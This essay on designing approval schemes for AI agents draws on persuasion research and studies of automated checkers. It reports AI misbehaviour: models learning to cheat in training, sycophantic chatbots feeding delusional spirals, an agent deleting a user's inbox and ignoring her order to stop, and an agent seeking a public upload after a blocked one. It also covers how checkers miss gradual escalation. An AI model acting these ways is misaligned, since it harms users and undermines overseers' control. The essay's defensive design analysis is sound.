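These results resemble self-perception in people, who sometimes infer their attitudes from what they have done. Someone who cheats without being asked may conclude that they are a cheat, but has no reason to if they cheated because a game's rules allowed it. A model likewise seems to change less when the training prompt gives it an excuse for what it does. But only the pattern of behaviour is similar, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces it in people and models.

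One possible explanation resembles self-perception. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that language models learn to simulate many characters from the text they read, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, rewarding a model for cheating without permission could favour a character who cheats in general, while rewarding it for permitted cheating would not. But training would select the character, whereas in self-perception a person draws a conclusion about themselves.

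Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to interpret its own conduct. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, training puts little pressure on the model to change further in order to cheat. In most of their experiments, the prompts that most strongly produced a behaviour at the start of training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

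Two findings fit poorly with the idea that models draw humanlike inferences about themselves from their actions. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended that view when challenged, so learning to cheat should not have led it to think badly of itself. Yet it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its stated view may have been too shallow to affect what it learned. In Dubiński's models, a prompt with the opposite meaning to the excuse revived the bad behaviour, which should not happen if the models had learned from the excuse's meaning.

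The closest comparison with human experiments is *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), in which Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write essays for or against something. Its stated attitudes shifted towards the position it had argued, and much more so when the instructions gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues leave open how far this reflects the way people change their minds. A critical commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argues that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers without the model having anything like a self. The 39-laboratory study did not find the effect of choice in people. GPT-4o may have shown the textbook result more clearly than people do because its training data included descriptions of that result.

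## What follows for the design of approval schemes

The argument for redesigning approvals in the light of radicalization research runs as follows:

1. People can sincerely accept every step on a path to something they would have refused at the outset.
2. Identifiable mechanisms cause this.
3. Those mechanisms also act on whoever approves an AI's actions one at a time.
4. Approving single steps is therefore not enough to keep an AI within limits its users would endorse.

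### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is safe if it claims only what can happen. Shuttle engineers certified O-ring damage in 1985 that they would have rejected in 1981, and Aum Shinrikyo's Tomomitsu Niimi started with yoga and ended up taking part in nerve gas attacks. Nobody knows how common such paths are, because most people who start on one seem to leave it, and researchers rarely count those who leave.

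Premise 2 is the weakest because the mechanisms that best match the popular idea of a slippery slope have the poorest evidence. The foot-in-the-door effect is small and seems to require that the request serve a good cause, the penny-jar experiment failed to replicate, and the 39-laboratory study found no effect of free choice on attitudes. More ordinary explanations have better evidence. People give in when refusing means a confrontation, they can't object to facts they don't have, and they stop reading what they are asked to approve. None of these requires the steps to grow gradually, so an agent could get a single large request past an approver in the same ways.

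Premise 3 holds for some mechanisms. Experiments on approvers, such as Anthropic's test with planted commands and the consent ledger study, have shown both failing attention and missing facts, but none of them tested for a moving reference point.

The conclusion still holds, because it does not depend on psychology. If the harm lies in a combination of steps and each prompt shows only one, a tireless approver with fixed standards will still miss it. But the conclusion is modest, because other schemes may be no better. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action by hand blocked more overreach than people who had written rules beforehand.

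### How approvers differ from recruits

Members of the Unification Church courted workshop guests by never leaving them alone and praising whatever they could. A permission prompt, which is a line of code with two or three buttons, involves no such courtship, but people can warm to software anyway. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions, found that participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and useful. A developer who feels that way about a coding agent may give it the benefit of the doubt, though the agent may have earned some of that trust.

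An employer can also switch approvers partway through a task, which isn't possible with a recruit's conversion. For example, step 12 of the branch cleanup could go to someone who approved none of the first eleven. Switching approvers helps companies with several reviewers, but not a developer working alone.

Approvers see other people outside work and can ask a colleague about a strange request, unlike the residents of Jonestown, who had nobody outside to ask. Heavy use of chatbots might weaken this protection a little. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. However, the laboratory experiments asked them immediately afterwards, and confiding in a chatbot is very different from refusing to consult a colleague about a strange request.

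Finally, an approver can often undo the action. Someone who notices in time can restore a deleted branch from another copy, though nobody can recall a leaked file. But the option to undo can also make people careless. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result.

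### Whether speed and framing make up the difference

An agent can make more requests in an afternoon than a recruiter makes in a year, and it can choose the wording of each one. If frequent, well-worded requests wear people down, approvers, despite their advantages, could be worse off than recruits.

The best test of slow influence by an AI gives little support for this fear. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four ordinary weeks, some participants got a version that argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about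 ten times as much. In weekly surveys, the effect of the hidden persuasion did not clearly grow.

The hidden persuader had too few openings to bring up basic income. Of the people assigned to it, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This explains only part of the gap between the hidden persuader and the open conversation. If the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would still have been only about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

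An agent that needs permission has many chances to persuade the user, because every prompt puts its request directly in front of them. In that respect it is more like the open persuader, and the effects of open persuasion can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and that the change had grown slightly when measured at least two weeks later. Most permission prompts contain no argument, so the danger is greatest where the agent is allowed to give reasons for its requests.

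When an agent's explanation changes a developer's mind, that doesn't prove harm, because the explanation may have persuaded them of something true. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that talking to AI models shifted people's views in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length with balanced information.

### Drift in long conversations with chatbots

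Some chatbot users partly resemble both recruits and approvers. They accept one reply at a time, with no group around them, and a few end up with beliefs that would have astonished them at the start. Researchers and journalists call this a delusional spiral.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Each side also encouraged the other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and conversations continued for more than twice as long after such messages. These are correlations in an extreme sample that excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how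 often spirals happen or whether the chatbots caused them. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots the conversation histories of 18 such users and found that they still behaved in ways typical of the spirals.

This can happen even to users who reason well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who revises each belief by exactly as much as the evidence seems to warrant. Even this user can spiral into delusion if the chatbot tends to agree with them. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the effect but does not remove it, since the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. A permission prompt such as "Delete 34 matching branches" can mislead in the same way, because it is accurate but leaves out whose branches they are.

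*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by running an automated classifier over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifier flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

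Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs mostly escalated, as users sought confirmation, got it, and built on it. Conversations in which users handed over decisions mostly stayed level. Approving an agent's actions is more like handing over decisions, so approvers may be less prone to this kind of drift than the escalating conversations suggest. But the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed a change that took weeks.

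They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. In the main sample, for example, some people had sent a message Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

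This only weakly suggests that people approve at the time and regret it later, because the high and low ratings came from different conversations and nobody asked the same users twice. The classifier also often recognized harmful actions by the user's regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more worrying, because training a model directly on those ratings would reward it for misleading people. Developers usually train on the output of a preference model, which predicts people's ratings, and this may reduce the problem. When Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 invented prompts, it neither favoured nor discouraged the risky replies overall.

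### Comparing each step with the original instruction

Developers who use agents already do more than approve single steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they also set limits before a task, plan it with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Possible measures extend these habits or change what happens at the approval prompt.

The simplest change is to add a line to every approval prompt repeating the user's instruction. This counters the tendency to judge each action against the last one approved. At step 12, the developer would see "clean up old branches" beside the request to delete 34 shared ones. None of the approval experiments tested this change alone. The consent ledger study repeated the user's restriction, but always together with the history of earlier steps.

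A version of Anthropic's automated check that was given only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The check therefore needs the user's instruction to avoid blocking requested actions, even though including it lets a few more dangerous actions through.

Repeating the instruction fails when the instruction is vague. "Clean up old branches" doesn't exclude branches on the server, and a developer who has just approved eleven steps may take it to include them.

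### Approving plans

A plan shows how the steps are meant to combine before anyone has invested time in them, so it counters both violations that build up across steps and the reluctance to abandon a half-finished job. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but Felder and colleagues cite another coding system whose users approved 82%.

Six of the ten practitioners interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them without scrutiny. One later found that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes. Another said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan.

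To improve on this, Felder and colleagues built a system that turns the plan into an editable document with its assumptions marked. They tested it against ordinary planning with 16 developers. With the new system, developers made more of their changes to what the software should do and how to check it, and fewer to how the plan looked. They also took longer and felt more in control. The shift in what they changed is more informative than the feeling of control, since Yan's participants felt in control whether or not they blocked much.

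Even a carefully read plan can fail because the agent departs from it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which agents often departed from their plans, and in which a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. A plan can also fail because of a fact that neither the reviewer nor the agent knows. One interviewee's agent proposed a design that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Plan approval therefore needs a second check that stops the agent when it leaves the plan.

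### Showing combined effects

When the harm comes from a combination of steps, the approver needs to see the earlier steps with the current one. The consent ledger is the best-tested measure of this kind. It more than halved approvals of unsafe requests, though each decision took about twice as long. But nobody has shown that people would keep reading such a display if only one request in a thousand were unsafe.

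Users may skip a display that is too long. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they often skip the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much of it. One practitioner thought that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". A useful display for step 12 might therefore be a single line, such as "34 branches, 9 of them with unfinished work by other people".

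The facts must also come from somewhere other than the agent, which may have misunderstood them. Anthropic now gives its automated check two such facts. Before the agent sends code anywhere, the check's input includes whether the destination is public. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the input includes what that work is.

### Limits fixed in advance

A limit that the approver sets in advance still holds if the approver changes, as Gandhi does in the story of the pills, and it needs no further attention. Yan's experiment is the closest test of such limits, and it suggests that people avoid committing themselves. Only 16 of the 140 rules that participants wrote were "never" rules, though these automatically blocked 31 actions that went beyond the task. The most common choice was "ask", which put off the decision until the moment when the request looked useful.

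Yan recruited extra participants for the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison between groups in that experiment. The experiment also lasted only minutes, so it can't show whether a fixed limit protects someone whose standards have slipped over months.

Software can fail to enforce a limit even when the person keeps to it. Yan tested a program that used an AI model to sort 120 tools into categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is even less reliable. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

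For this reason Willison prefers a sandbox, a closed environment that physically restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, to any protection that relies on an AI's judgement. Sandboxes are less convenient, however, and Anthropic reports that each new capability needs its own configuration. Anthropic's check is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending private code or passwords outside. A user who wants to take one of these actions anyway must leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally. The extra effort gives users a moment to reconsider, but they can still bypass the limit meant to restrain them.

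### Fresh and rotating reviewers

Bringing in a new reviewer should counter fatigue, and perhaps the wish to defend earlier decisions. Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands more often early in a session than late, and people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it as the months passed. This evidence is indirect because neither study rotated reviewers. It doesn't show how long a reviewer stays fresh or whether a break would restore their attention.

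A new reviewer may also do worse than the one they replace. Someone who takes over at step 12 without the history can't compare the current state with the starting point, like the self-torturer with amnesia. With the full history, the new reviewer can judge the whole series, but needs time to read it and may take a colleague's eleven approvals as a sign that everything is fine. Companies that try rotation could show new reviewers the earlier actions but hide the earlier verdicts.

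### Making refusal cheap

Milgram's participants obeyed far less often when they could stop without a confrontation, so making refusal easy should help where the approver already has doubts. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and the session continues. The check wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent usually has to make one more attempt after each mistake. A person's refusal could work the same way, with a "no, find another way" button that doesn't require the approver to give a reason.

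Asking earlier also means that less work is lost if the person refuses. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested intermediate checks with 48 people supervising long tasks. The checks cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred them. However, the experiment was about efficiency, and it does not show that people would refuse dangerous requests more often.

A refusal that has little consequence for the agent can lead to another request. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An agent that keeps looking for alternatives will eventually find one that a tired approver accepts. After repeated refusals, Anthropic's check passes the decision to a person, who may be the weaker check.

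### Outside review

A second opinion from someone with no stake in the task can counter both missing information and changes in the approver's judgment. The evidence comes mostly from outside software. Full obedience in Milgram's experiment fell to 10% when two peers rebelled, and several members of high-control groups left after talking with someone who had doubts. None of the approval experiments measured the effect of a second opinion.

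Layers of review don't guarantee an outside view. NASA put every shuttle flight through several layers, but the reviewers at each one started from the damage that earlier reviews had accepted. For the branch cleanup, a message to the people who last worked on the branches would be more useful than a sign-off from the developer's manager, because they know what the branches contain. Messaging them takes their time and delays the job. Someone also has to realize that they should be asked, which the developer overlooked.

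Outsiders can also test the checker instead of reviewing each action. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated checker with invented dangerous actions and advised on repairs. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the repaired checker caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that outside testing finds faults the builders can fix. The test doesn't show how well the checker would catch an agent's honest mistakes.

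### Automated reviewers

Automated review has the strongest evidence as a remedy for approval fatigue, since Anthropic's check caught far more of the planted commands than its testers did. It uses some computing power but spares people most approval prompts. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have been the first to adopt it.

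Anthropic's check on agent actions is less reliable against gradual escalation, because it can mistake an earlier approval for permission. An agent's explanations could make this worse, so Anthropic hides them from the check. The check performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and command results. Without them, however, it can't always tell whether the agent found a file name in a reliable source or made it up.

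An unapproved action can also seem authorized when one agent delegates it to another, because the first agent's instruction looks like a user's request to the second. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it.

Detecting an overstep does little good if a person then approves it. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved 46% of them. The approval prompt described each action neutrally and gave no recommendation. A stronger warning might have helped, and so might letting the reviewing model refuse actions itself, as Anthropic's does. However, such a reviewer would sometimes block actions the user wants.

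### The branch cleanup under two schemes

Suppose the developer's team combines plan approval, a fixed limit and a display of combined effects. The limit is that the shared server blocks any agent from deleting a branch until the person who last worked on it agrees. If the developer reads the plan and crosses out the steps on the server, the agent stops after step 5 and the colleagues never hear about it. The table shows the harder case, in which the developer skims the plan and approves it. The second column gives the original story, and the third predicts what would happen under this combination, which none of the studies tested.

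| Step | Approving each step alone | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | No plan | The plan mentions the server, and the developer approves it without noticing |
| 1–3: inspect local branches | Three approvals | No prompts, because the plan covers these steps |
| 4–5: delete seven local branches | Two approvals | One prompt warns that two of the seven contain work saved nowhere else, and the developer keeps them |
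| 6–9: read the server's list, write and test a script | Four approvals | No prompts |
| 10: delete one shared branch as a trial | One approval | The server refuses and asks the branch's owner |
| 11: widen the script | One approval | No prompt |
| 12: delete 34 shared branches | One approval, and colleagues lose their work | One prompt lists the branches by owner, and the server deletes only those whose owners agree |

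The combined scheme needn't take the developer longer. At the speeds in the consent ledger study, twelve short prompts would take a little over three minutes. Two fuller prompts would take just over one minute, leaving about two minutes for the plan. Delay is the bigger problem, because a colleague on holiday could hold up the cleanup for a week.

The limit provides most of the protection in this version because it doesn't rely on the developer's attention. Someone who skims the plan may well skim the prompts too, so those two measures can fail together. The limit also has gaps. If the agent renames the old branches instead of deleting them, it keeps to the rule, but colleagues may not be able to find their work. If waiting for owners becomes annoying enough, an administrator may switch the limit off for an afternoon and forget to switch it back on.
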